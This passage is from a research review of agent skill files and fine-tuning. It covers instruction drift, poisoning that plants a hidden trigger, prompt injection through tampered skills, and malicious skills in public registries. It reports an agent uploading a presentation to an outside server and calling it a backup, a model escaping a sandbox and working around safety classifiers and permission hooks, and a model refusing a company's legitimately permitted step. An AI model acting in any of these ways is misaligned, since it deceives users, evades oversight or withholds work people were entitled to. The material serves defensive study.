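Engineers who build agents have noticed fading too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit, but which eventually stops. The paper attributes this to the model attending more to recent messages and less to the initial instructions as the conversation grows. The remedy was to insert short reminders during the session, which worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages. The paper gives no figures for these observations.

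Distance may be only part of the explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares long jobs under three conditions: the normal context, a context padded with extra text, and a compressed one. With the normal context, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. Padding made the decline no steeper, which suggests that the number of dependent steps causes it, rather than the amount of text. With compression, the odds fell by about half per doubling. The study measured task success rather than obedience to a rule, but the compression result is relevant because harnesses condense long conversations to save space. The risk from compression is presumably why Superpowers reloads its initial instructions after Pi condenses a conversation.

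An agent can also repeatedly break a rule that is still in its instructions. In one household task in *SkillFM*, the agent had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a drawer. Its skill included a rule never to pick up the first roll again after placing it. The agent took that roll back out three times, at steps 16, 35 and 48, and ran out of steps before finding a second one.

A trained habit can't drop out of the context as an instruction can, but the context can still affect it. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes a test built from 57 long sessions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers took snapshots at various points, including before and after the harness condensed the conversation, and checked how models behaved when they continued from each one. They tested 23 models on a representative session, and even leading models drifted away from their usual assistant manner.

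That manner comes largely from training, so the drift suggests that fine-tuning does not guarantee consistent behavior. The weights stay the same throughout a session, but the model's behavior also depends on the context, which grows long in a long session. *ContextEcho* does not compare trained habits with those loaded from a file, and trained habits may well fade more slowly. A file does have one practical advantage, because a harness can reload it partway through the session.

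### From one release to the next

When a vendor replaces a model, an instruction file can be reused unchanged, but its effect may differ on the new model. Fine-tuned behavior stays the same on the old model, but the new one lacks it until someone fine-tunes that model too.

Even vendors, who retrain their own models all the time, do not get identical behavior from them. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to compare the values that different Claude models express, such as how far each leans toward emotional warmth or rigor. According to the paper, each model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other training decisions. In Parikh's tests, a leading question made early Claude models agree more and recent ones agree less, which shows that a trained habit can reverse within one product line.

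Fine-tuning methods can carry over to new models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied its improved methods to every model released since Opus 4.5, and that alignment improved. In experiments on a small Claude model, the gains also lasted through a later round of training with rewards, which could have erased them. The best methods of Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on. A team that keeps its training examples and tests could repeat the work on a new model. It would have to pay for the training and check the result each time, whereas an instruction file is free to copy and only has to be checked.

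Fine-tuning does offer one kind of stability that no instruction file can. If a team trains a model with downloadable weights and keeps its own copy, nobody else can change that model. With a fixed harness and fixed instructions, the team can expect the same behavior next year. A file loaded into a vendor's product, by contrast, depends on a model and a system prompt that the vendor may replace at any time. But the team that keeps its own model also gets none of the improvements in newer models, which is a serious drawback in late 2026.

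### From one vendor to another

An adapter is a set of adjustments to the weights of a particular model. It can't be applied to a model with a different architecture, because that model has different weights, arranged differently. Zhang, He and colleagues make this point about LatentSkill and several similar methods, including Skill0, which gradually removes the written skill during training until the model can work without it. These methods all save space in the context but tie the skill to one model.

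Text isn't tied to one model in that way. For their own method, the researchers trained a separate system on skills drawn from Qwen3-8B's experience, and it writes a new text skill for each task. When models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families used these skills on the household tasks, their success rates rose by between 21.5 and 43.4 percentage points without further training. Because each skill was written for a specific task, a developer shouldn't expect gains of that size from a general bundle. The gains also varied twofold across models, which resembles the uneven transfer of written skills between coding models.

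Customers cannot fine-tune the models behind the best-known coding agents on their own, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. A vendor may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it then decides which models customers can train, by which methods, and for how long the trained version stays available. A team that wanted the same trained behavior in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI would need all three vendors to offer the service for the right model, and would then have to train and test three times.

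Someone who publishes an instruction file of working habits on GitHub can't fine-tune the models that strangers will use it with. For open-weight models such as GLM, Kimi or Qwen, anyone with enough hardware can train the weights and share the result, though each adapter works only with the model it was made for. For closed models, the provider does most of the fine-tuning, and users can respond to the changes with instruction files.

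### Reading it and taking it out

Dhuri's experiment with the idempotency rule showed that reading an instruction file doesn't reveal everything, but a reviewer can at least question its text. A fine-tuned model's weights contain no such text to review.

Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by examining what happens inside a model. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into parts people can understand. Over the past year, it has shifted toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of specific unwanted behaviors. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

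Fine-tuning is easier to undo than to inspect. A developer can detach an adapter or go back to the previous version of the model. But a team that trains five habits into a model through full fine-tuning can't later remove just one, whereas it could delete a single line from an instruction file.

Since the weights are unreadable, a careful team would inspect the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can fail. They fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples, meant to instill a hidden trait, which in one experiment was answering in German. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German. When the same examples were mixed with harmless ones, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained a certain name and to none of the prompts without it.

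The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned. After training only on poisoned data containing examples of cheating on graded tasks, 6.7% were. Adding harmless examples raised the figure to 15.7%, but only under the special instructions that had accompanied the cheating examples. Under an ordinary prompt, it stayed about where it had been before training, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

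The harmful effect came from the combination, so a team can test each batch of data separately, find every batch harmless, and still end up with a model that has a hidden fault. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they had constructed themselves, and they did not test full fine-tuning of larger models, so their results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to have this effect. But a developer who distrusts a stranger's 65-line file has more reason to distrust a stranger's training set, which may contain thousands of examples and leaves no readable text in the trained model.

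### Checks outside the model

Instruction files and fine-tuning both make a behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. For rules that must hold, developers can run checks outside the model, such as the hooks and permission settings Anthropic already recommends. Writing these checks by hand takes time, so *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that generates them from a context file.

The instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, forbids the command `npm run compile`. If an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks it and returns a message with the rule and what to do instead. Other checks look for banned patterns in the changed code or for files in the wrong folder. For rules that require judgment, such as one against using another component's stored data, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

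Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug fixes in 12 Python projects. The agent was GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. A language model had written the AGENTS.md files from each project's existing documentation. In the first condition, the agent had only the file. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's work against the file and sent comments. In the third, the agent got messages from ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback were limited to five rounds.

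| Condition | Final changes with no violation | Bugs fixed | Average time |
| - | - | - | - |
| File only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| File and review by a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The checks cut the share of changes with a violation from about a third to about an eighth. The remaining violations all concerned the code itself, and none involved forbidden commands or the project's structure. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs, so the rules did not hinder its work. Extra rounds of work can't fully explain the improvement, because the agent had just as many available with the reviewing model and did no better than with the file alone.

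The 88.3% may be inflated, because violations were identified by ContextCov's own checks. An agent that revises its work until those checks pass will naturally do well on them. People reviewed 384 violations that the tool had flagged in the projects' existing code and found that 82.8% were real, so about one in six was a false alarm. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from agents following rules that nobody wrote.

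ContextCov's false alarms come partly from a design choice to read ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it responds to "Use pnpm" by blocking three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that this forces authors to write clearer rules. The generated checks are ordinary code that a developer can read, edit or switch off.

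Such checks are more consistent across models than instruction files or training, because a program that blocks a command does so whichever model issued it. Models may still differ in how well they respond to the message, and Sharma tested only one model.

Programs and permission settings can enforce only some behavioral instructions. A program can check whether a test file changed before the code did, and a permission setting can make an agent wait for approval before it edits anything. But no simple program can tell whether the agent should have asked a question, or whether its solution is more complicated than the problem requires. For those habits, a developer still depends on how the model responds to written instructions or on its training.

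ContextCov also does not protect against a malicious instruction file. It is designed to prevent agents from accidentally damaging a project, on the assumption that authorized maintainers wrote the instructions and that the repository contains nothing malicious. If a stranger's bundle contains a harmful rule, a tool that enforces the file will enforce that rule too.

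## Why can a model be misled by a file it was told to follow?

A harness loads a stranger's rules the same way it loads the developer's own, so a harmful rule reaches the model along with the useful ones. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model loads makes it act against its user's wishes. In the more familiar form, the text is in data the agent is asked to process. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, one email contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages, and the agent forwards them. This can happen because the model receives the request and the email as a single sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to obey the request than the email, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

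Most defenses try to separate instructions from data. Some mark outside text so that the model can recognize it, some train the model to ignore instructions in that text, and others search data for text that looks like an instruction. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, first pointed out that searching for instructions doesn't work against a harmful skill, because every line of a skill is an instruction. Instructions to an agent are suspicious in an email, but a skill needs them to be useful.

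Other defenses fit skills badly too. Vendors train models to rank their sources of instructions, for example by putting the system prompt above the user. According to *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), this ranking is brittle under attack. It also doesn't settle how to treat a skill, which the user installed and wants the agent to follow. Stricter designs decide what the agent may do based on trusted sources, such as the user's request, before it reads anything else. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this conflicts with the purpose of skills, which is to give the agent new instructions while it works.

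A misled agent can do serious damage because it acts with its user's permissions. Li and colleagues compare skills with the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A plugin ran on its provider's servers and could perform only the operations it had declared in advance. A skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent can do, and its author doesn't have to declare what it needs.

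Approval prompts offer less protection than they seem to. In October 2025, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko had Claude Code edit a presentation using a skill they had tampered with. When Claude Code asked permission for routine commands, they chose the option not to be asked again. That approval also covered a harmful step, so the agent uploaded the presentation to an outside server without asking again. In its closing summary, the agent described the upload as a backup.

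### The same line in two workplaces

Some harmful instructions are easy to recognize, such as one to delete all the user's files. Others can't be judged from the text alone. Suppose a skill for writing reports includes a step that copies each finished report to an outside server. At one company, the server belongs to the firm's backup provider and the copy is mandatory. At another, nobody knows who owns the server, and the reports contain patients' records. The instruction is the same in both cases, so to judge it, a person or a model has to know who runs the server, what the reports contain and what the company allows.

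The Skill-Inject benchmark, published in February 2026, tests both kinds of injection. Its 23 skills cover work such as editing documents, machine learning and handling payments. It combines 30 plainly harmful injections and 41 context-dependent ones with ordinary user tasks to make 202 pairs, 76 of the first kind and 126 of the second. Each agent worked in an isolated container. Afterward, a language model examined the agent's output, files and command log to decide whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction.

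The agents faced the context-dependent cases under three conditions: no stated policy, a policy that forbade the injected action, and a policy that allowed it. An ideal agent would never carry out a forbidden action and would always carry out an allowed one. Without a policy, the right response is debatable.

The table shows how often agents carried out the injected instruction. The GPT models ran in Codex CLI, the Claude models in Claude Code and the Gemini models in Gemini CLI.

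| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Policy forbids it | Policy allows it |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
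| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its text gives a range of 41.0% to 79.0% for the cases without a policy, but its detailed results, used here, are lower. The percentages are also based on 82 plainly harmful and 139 context-dependent cases, a few more than the official counts. These discrepancies don't much affect the large differences between models, but the gap between Haiku and Opus in the first column is only six cases and could be chance.

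A policy that forbade the action lowered the rate for 10 of the 11 models with detailed results. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The test favored warnings because each policy was written for the specific action in the injection. A real company is unlikely to have a written rule against the exact action an attacker tries.

The last two columns show how well a model used the policy to tell a legitimate step from a harmful one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's rate of carrying out instructions was 29.5 points higher when the policy allowed them than when it forbade them. For Sonnet 4.5 the difference was only 6.4 points, and Opus 4.5 carried out fewer instructions with permission than without it. The researchers think the statement of permission made Opus more suspicious. In one run it completed the user's task, declined the extra step, and described the policy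 as malicious text made to look official. Other versions of the policy text did not reliably change this.

That caution protects a user from an attacker, but Opus 4.5 would also almost never follow a company's genuine backup rule. The comparison between vendors is slightly unfair because the policy was in the system prompt for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but in AGENTS.md for Codex.

### Low rates for the wrong reasons

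A model can also avoid an injected instruction without recognizing anything wrong with it. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, had the lowest injection rate. Schmotz and colleagues attribute this largely to its small context, which could not hold many of the skill files, so the model missed the harmful instructions along with the useful ones. Haiku 4.5 had low injection rates throughout, but it completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks when there was no policy, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

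*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of resistance that a success rate doesn't distinguish. A model may identify the injected instruction as illegitimate and decline it, or it may never act on the instruction because it doesn't fit what the model is doing at that moment. The second kind is poor protection because it may disappear if a vendor trains its next model to follow instruction files more faithfully, which most users would welcome.

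Agents also carried out injections more often when the harmful part was in an accompanying script than when it was in the text of the skill. The rates were 62.8% versus 53.7% for plainly harmful injections and 71.8% versus 53.8% for context-dependent ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it.

A single run also understates the risk from a published file, because each installation is another chance for the attack to succeed. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each of 36 plainly harmful injections five times, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% of them at least once, GPT-5.2-Codex 61.1%, and Opus 4.5 19.4%. GPT-5.2's rate was about twice its rate in single runs, but the comparison is rough because the single runs used a different set of cases.

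### Does a file that is safe on one model stay safe on another?

Vendors have since replaced every model in the table, so its rates no longer describe what a developer would install today, but the differences between models within one vendor's product are still informative. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are closely related and ran in the same harness, yet GPT-5.2-Codex carried out more than twice as many plainly harmful instructions. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 carried out over five times as many as the smaller Haiku 4.5. If a developer had used a bundle with Haiku for a month without trouble, they would still have had little reason to believe it was safe with Sonnet.

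Newer models differ just as widely. *Poisoned Skills* (October 2026) reports the same attack through a skill file on seven models. It succeeded in 13.7% of cases on GLM-5.3-Flash and 68.9% on Gemma 4 26B. The average was 44.8%, compared with 0.5% without the injection. The study measured jailbreaks, in which a model helps with requests it would normally refuse, so its rates can't be compared with those of Skill-Inject. The order of the models changed little when the researchers varied the attack, which suggests that susceptibility is a fairly stable trait of a model. But they caution that other agents or attacks could produce a different ranking.

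A public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, provides evidence on how attacks carry over from one model to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harm and gave the user no sign of it. The injected text was in data such as emails, web pages and code comments, so these attacks were in principle easier to defend against than harmful skills.

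The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 44 attacks had worked on Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, but the difference between the two directions is too large to be due to these problems alone.

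If harmful skills behave similarly, a file that misleads the most resistant model will probably mislead the others too, but a file that fails to mislead it may still mislead the cheaper model that a colleague uses. Anyone testing a bundle for a team that uses several models should therefore include the least resistant one.

### Are more capable models harder to mislead?

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack in early 2026. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but the attack rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general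 ability.

Even the ranking of models within a family depended on the test. In the competition, the larger Claude models were more resistant, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. But in Skill-Inject, Haiku had the lowest rates of the three. Without a policy, Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash carried out 67.6% of the context-dependent instructions, compared with 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

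Vendors have made a lot of progress since then, at least against injections in data. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate in coding scenarios was 0.3%. In about half of its coding runs, a safety classifier passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but the attack success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

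These rates depend heavily on the attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In the September system card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, its rate is 4.8%. An attacker who adapts to the model succeeds more often. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

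These results don't replace the February figures for skills. A model can learn to ignore orders in an email because of where they appear. With a skill, it has to judge whether the requested action is harmful. That is closer to refusing a malicious request from a user, an ability that can develop separately from resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious user requests in agentic tests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those agentic tests without the safeguards it adds in its products.

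There is less public evidence about the latest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a harmful skill may not need a jailbreak if the action it calls for looks like ordinary work.

### Limiting the damage

One reply is that a misleading file matters less if the agent can't do much harm. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted, giving it only the permissions its task needs, and requiring separate authorization for actions with effects outside the agent's workspace. Like hooks, these fixed limits hold for every vendor's model.

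There is some direct evidence that limits on outgoing traffic work. After the harmful upload succeeded in Claude Code, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko put the same skill into the web version of Claude. The model was misled in the same way, but the upload failed because the product allowed outgoing traffic only to services that distribute software packages. The researchers then found a second route that the limit did not cover, which could leak a password from the presentation if the user opened a link. This test involved one skill in one product, so it doesn't show how often such limits succeed.

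Many users rely on a softer limit. Claude Code's default permission setting, auto mode, checks incoming material for injected text and uses a classifier to block actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. But both layers rely on software judgments that can be wrong, unlike a rule that cuts off the network. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in August 2026, that got past auto mode about 80% of the time.

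A sandbox can fail too, and more capable models may be better at finding its flaws. During external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Its internal monitoring also found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks to finish the user's task. Nobody had misled the model in these cases, but a harmful file could lead a model to use the same abilities for a worse goal.

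Even a user with a sound sandbox has to decide how restrictive to make it. Li and colleagues point out that because a skill doesn't have to declare what it needs, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is adequate. A developer can start with no network access and no credentials, and add permissions only when the work fails without them. This takes effort and removes much of the convenience that made the skill attractive.

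A sandbox also can't stop harm that is contained in the work the agent was asked to produce. Schmotz and colleagues sort 76 attacks by the type of damage. In 26 of them the agent steals data, which limiting network access can often prevent. In another 19 the agent biases or manipulates its own output, which requires no forbidden command or outside server. The agent writes the flawed result in its assigned folder, and the developer takes it out of the sandbox and uses it.

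## How do harmful bundles reach users, and how common are they?

In Skill-Inject, researchers planted the harmful skills themselves. The risk to an ordinary developer depends on how often such files appear in public catalogues and who can alter a file between the author and the agent. Most studies count all skills together and don't separate out behavioral bundles, but bundles reach users by the same route.

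### From the author to the agent

Authors usually publish a skill in a public GitHub repository, and developers find it through a registry, a public catalogue of skills. Two large registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, fill their catalogues by crawling GitHub. Neither vetted the skills it listed when *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied them in January 2026. On ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, authors publish skills directly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication, while SkillsMP's now describes an automatic security scan at installation.

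Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The user approves nothing beyond the copy itself, as Pandey and colleagues point out. Different people can change the content at each step:

| Step | Who can change what the agent loads |
| - | - |
| Author's repository | The author, other people with write access, or someone who has taken over the account |
| Registry listing | The same people, if the listing follows the repository; the operator can remove it |
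| Copy in another repository | Whoever made the copy |
| Folder on the user's machine | The user, an automatic update, or any program or agent that can write to the folder |
| Material fetched during use | The owners of the packages, web pages and other skills that the file points to |

Changes on the user's own machine are easy to overlook. In a simulated Codex project, NVIDIA's security testers showed that a malicious software library can rewrite an agent's instruction files when the project is built. The security company Zenity (2026) found a published skill that silently replaced Anthropic's own skill for creating skills. In such cases, even a developer who had read the original file carefully would not know about the one the agent later loaded.

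*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counts over 2 million listings on SkillsMP and finds that developers reuse skills largely by copying and editing SKILL.md files. Registries do not track this reuse, so the copies are not linked to the original author. If the author fixes a mistake or a registry removes a malicious skill, the copies stay as they were. A developer who searches for a well-known bundle may also install a stranger's edited copy.

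### Careless, suspicious or malicious

Headlines about dangerous skills often group together careless weaknesses, suspicious patterns and proven malice. A careless weakness is a mistake by a well-meaning author, such as relying on an outdated package. A suspicious pattern is text or code that an attacker might write but an honest author might also need, such as a command that reads a password from the user's settings. Proven malice requires evidence of intent, such as researchers running a skill and seeing it send planted passwords to an undisclosed server.

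One widely cited figure covers all three. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, then analyzed the remaining 31,132. Their software flagged 8,126 of these (26.1%) for at least one weakness.

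Almost half of the flagged skills (12.8% of all skills) had only minor faults, such as not specifying exact versions of the packages they use. Another 8.1% of all skills had patterns that could be careless or malicious, and 5.2% had patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malice. Even those signs don't prove malice. When the researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear evidence of malicious intent in 23 and could not settle the question for the rest. So the study doesn't show that a quarter of the skills were malicious, only that a quarter deserved a closer look. It may also have missed some of the worst skills if registries or users had them removed before the researchers could download them.

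Liu, Chen and colleagues searched for malicious skills among 98,380 from the same two registries. A scan for suspicious patterns narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved in ways that warranted review. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One actor had published over half of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

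The true rate was probably higher. In a sample of 413 candidates that the researchers had not confirmed as malicious, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, they include roughly 80 attacks. Most of the sampled candidates contained code that never activated during the 60-second test, so what that code does remains uncertain. But even if all 4,287 candidates had been malicious, the rate would have been 4.4%, far below the 26.1% sometimes mistaken for the malicious share.

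A skill can also be dangerous because of what it is able to do, even without any fault or ill intent. Pandey and colleagues measured ability and intent separately for 6,309 listings on SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. One language model read each skill in full, and an agent then ran nearly all of them in a sandbox. Half of the listings could run system commands, and 70% had at least one ability that could have serious consequences. Only 338, or 5.4%, were judged suspicious or malicious.

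Those 338 verdicts are a model's scores, not confirmed cases. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat contained tools for attacking computer systems, which security professionals also use legitimately. A second scan of 89 skills gave the same verdict for 84% of them. The "harmless" verdicts are better supported, because people read 140 of those skills in full and found no missed threat.

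Among the listings that could do the most damage, 315 showed signs of malicious intent and 1,306 showed none. A developer who checks only for malicious intent will miss most of the skills that could do serious harm if someone altered them or misled the agent using them.

### Careless flaws and whether an agent reaches them

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked all 48,682 skills that ClawHub held in March 2026, but only for weaknesses left by carelessness. Such a weakness does no harm until an outsider exploits it. For example, a travel skill might take a destination from an email and insert it into a system command without checking it. If the sender writes a command in place of the destination, the computer may run it.

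Automatic tools flagged 848 skills for letting outside text run as code in this way. The researchers reviewed every case by hand and confirmed 315, or 0.65% of the registry. Most of the others were false alarms.

They then tested 200 of the flagged skills by giving them to a live agent, along with outside content that contained a harmless test command. The agent ran the command with 97 of the skills, but almost always in its own command line before the skill had started, so the skill's code did not cause this. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 10 of the 200 cases, or 5%.

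That 5% understates the danger of a real flaw, because 130 of the 200 skills were false alarms. The agent reached the flaw in 10 of the 70 skills with confirmed flaws, or one in seven. The test could not finish for 18 of the 200 skills because they lacked a package they needed. When the researchers fed test input directly to 22 flagged skills, without an agent, they exploited 21. The agent in the main test used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than those in today's coding agents, so current products may have quite different rates.

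The harness mattered more than the skills did. When Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the 97 successful cases with the original tool, the test command ran in 92 of them. It ran in 10 when they used a tool that passes text to a program without letting the command line interpret it. The same careless skill can therefore be much safer in one product than in another.

Outdated packages were more common than flaws in the skills' own code but less dangerous. Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions the researchers could determine, about half (1,555) used a version with a publicly known vulnerability. An agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 47 of them, or 3.0%. In most of the 1,555, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in 1.7% of cases, although more than half of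 these skills had received some update. A recent update is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked a skill's security.

### Risks inherited from other skills

A skill can tell the agent to use another skill, which may rely on a third. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026. Of these, 8.9% depended directly on another skill, 15.5% on software packages and 22.3% on outside services. In total, 36.6% had at least one dependency, because some skills had more than one kind.

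Authors rarely record these dependencies in a form that software can check. Only 1.4% of skills had a header field that could declare them, and only 20.1% gave their own version number. Names are also unreliable, because 58.7% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, nearly always with different content. An instruction to use a skill by name may therefore not determine which one the agent gets.

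One skill in the study, `windows-95-web-designer`, declares no software packages and names only three other skills. Those skills depend on others, and together they bring in 1,754 packages. Someone who read only the first SKILL.md would see none of them. This case is extreme, since the typical skill with dependencies brings in few beyond those it names.

Harmful content can arrive the same way. Jia and colleagues compared their data with security firms' lists of known malicious skills. Of 1.43 million skills, 194 were connected to something on those lists, 26 of them only through another skill. They also found 6,097 skills connected to text that matched a pattern for downloading and running remote code, 64% of them only through another skill. Such a match warrants a closer look but doesn't confirm a flaw, because legitimate installation instructions can look the same. The researchers also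 found copies of a known malicious skill still in someone else's repository, where other skills in the collection could use it.

A package that a skill depends on can also change after the author has finished the skill. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared a dependency, 99% had at least one without a fixed version. Users may get whatever version of that dependency is current when they install it. If an attacker takes over the package, the skill becomes dangerous even though its own files haven't changed.

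### Why the percentages disagree

Security firms have published their own counts. Koi searched ClawHub in early February 2026 and again two weeks later, and ESET (2026) analyzed skills from several popular repositories between March and May. The table compares their figures with the research teams' figures. The shares for both firms are calculated from their published counts.

| Source | Skills examined | What the source counted | Count | Share |
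| - | - | - | - | - |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one weakness or suspicious pattern | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malice confirmed by running the skill | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, second count | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | Under 8% |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 48,682 | Careless weakness confirmed by hand | 381 | 0.8% |
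| ESET | 900,000 | Suspicious | 25,000 | 2.8% |
| ESET | 900,000 | Malicious | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Suspicious or malicious, as scored by a model | 338 | 5.4% |

These numbers can't show a trend because the sources measured different things. Li, Guo and colleagues reached their count of 381 by combining the 315 skills with flawed code, the 47 with a reachable vulnerable package and 22 that print passwords or keys, with a few overlaps. It does not cover malice. Pandey's team left out the most popular skills and those nobody uses, so its rates do not describe whole registries.

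The measured rate also depends on the registry. Koi's first rate was about 75 times the one Liu, Chen and colleagues found, although the two counts were only weeks apart. Koi examined ClawHub during an organized campaign to fill it with malicious skills, while Liu, Chen and colleagues examined two other registries. A developer can't infer much from either rate about a skill from elsewhere.

ClawHub was also growing so fast that estimates of its share of malicious skills soon went out of date. Koi's 824 malicious skills would have made up less than 2% of the registry that Li, Guo and colleagues downloaded in March. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That would require a registry of about 4,000 skills, fewer than half as many as Koi counted when its own total of malicious skills passed 800. Unit 42, the research group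 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's early figure of about 17%. Interpreting any of these percentages requires knowing its date and the total number of skills it was based on.

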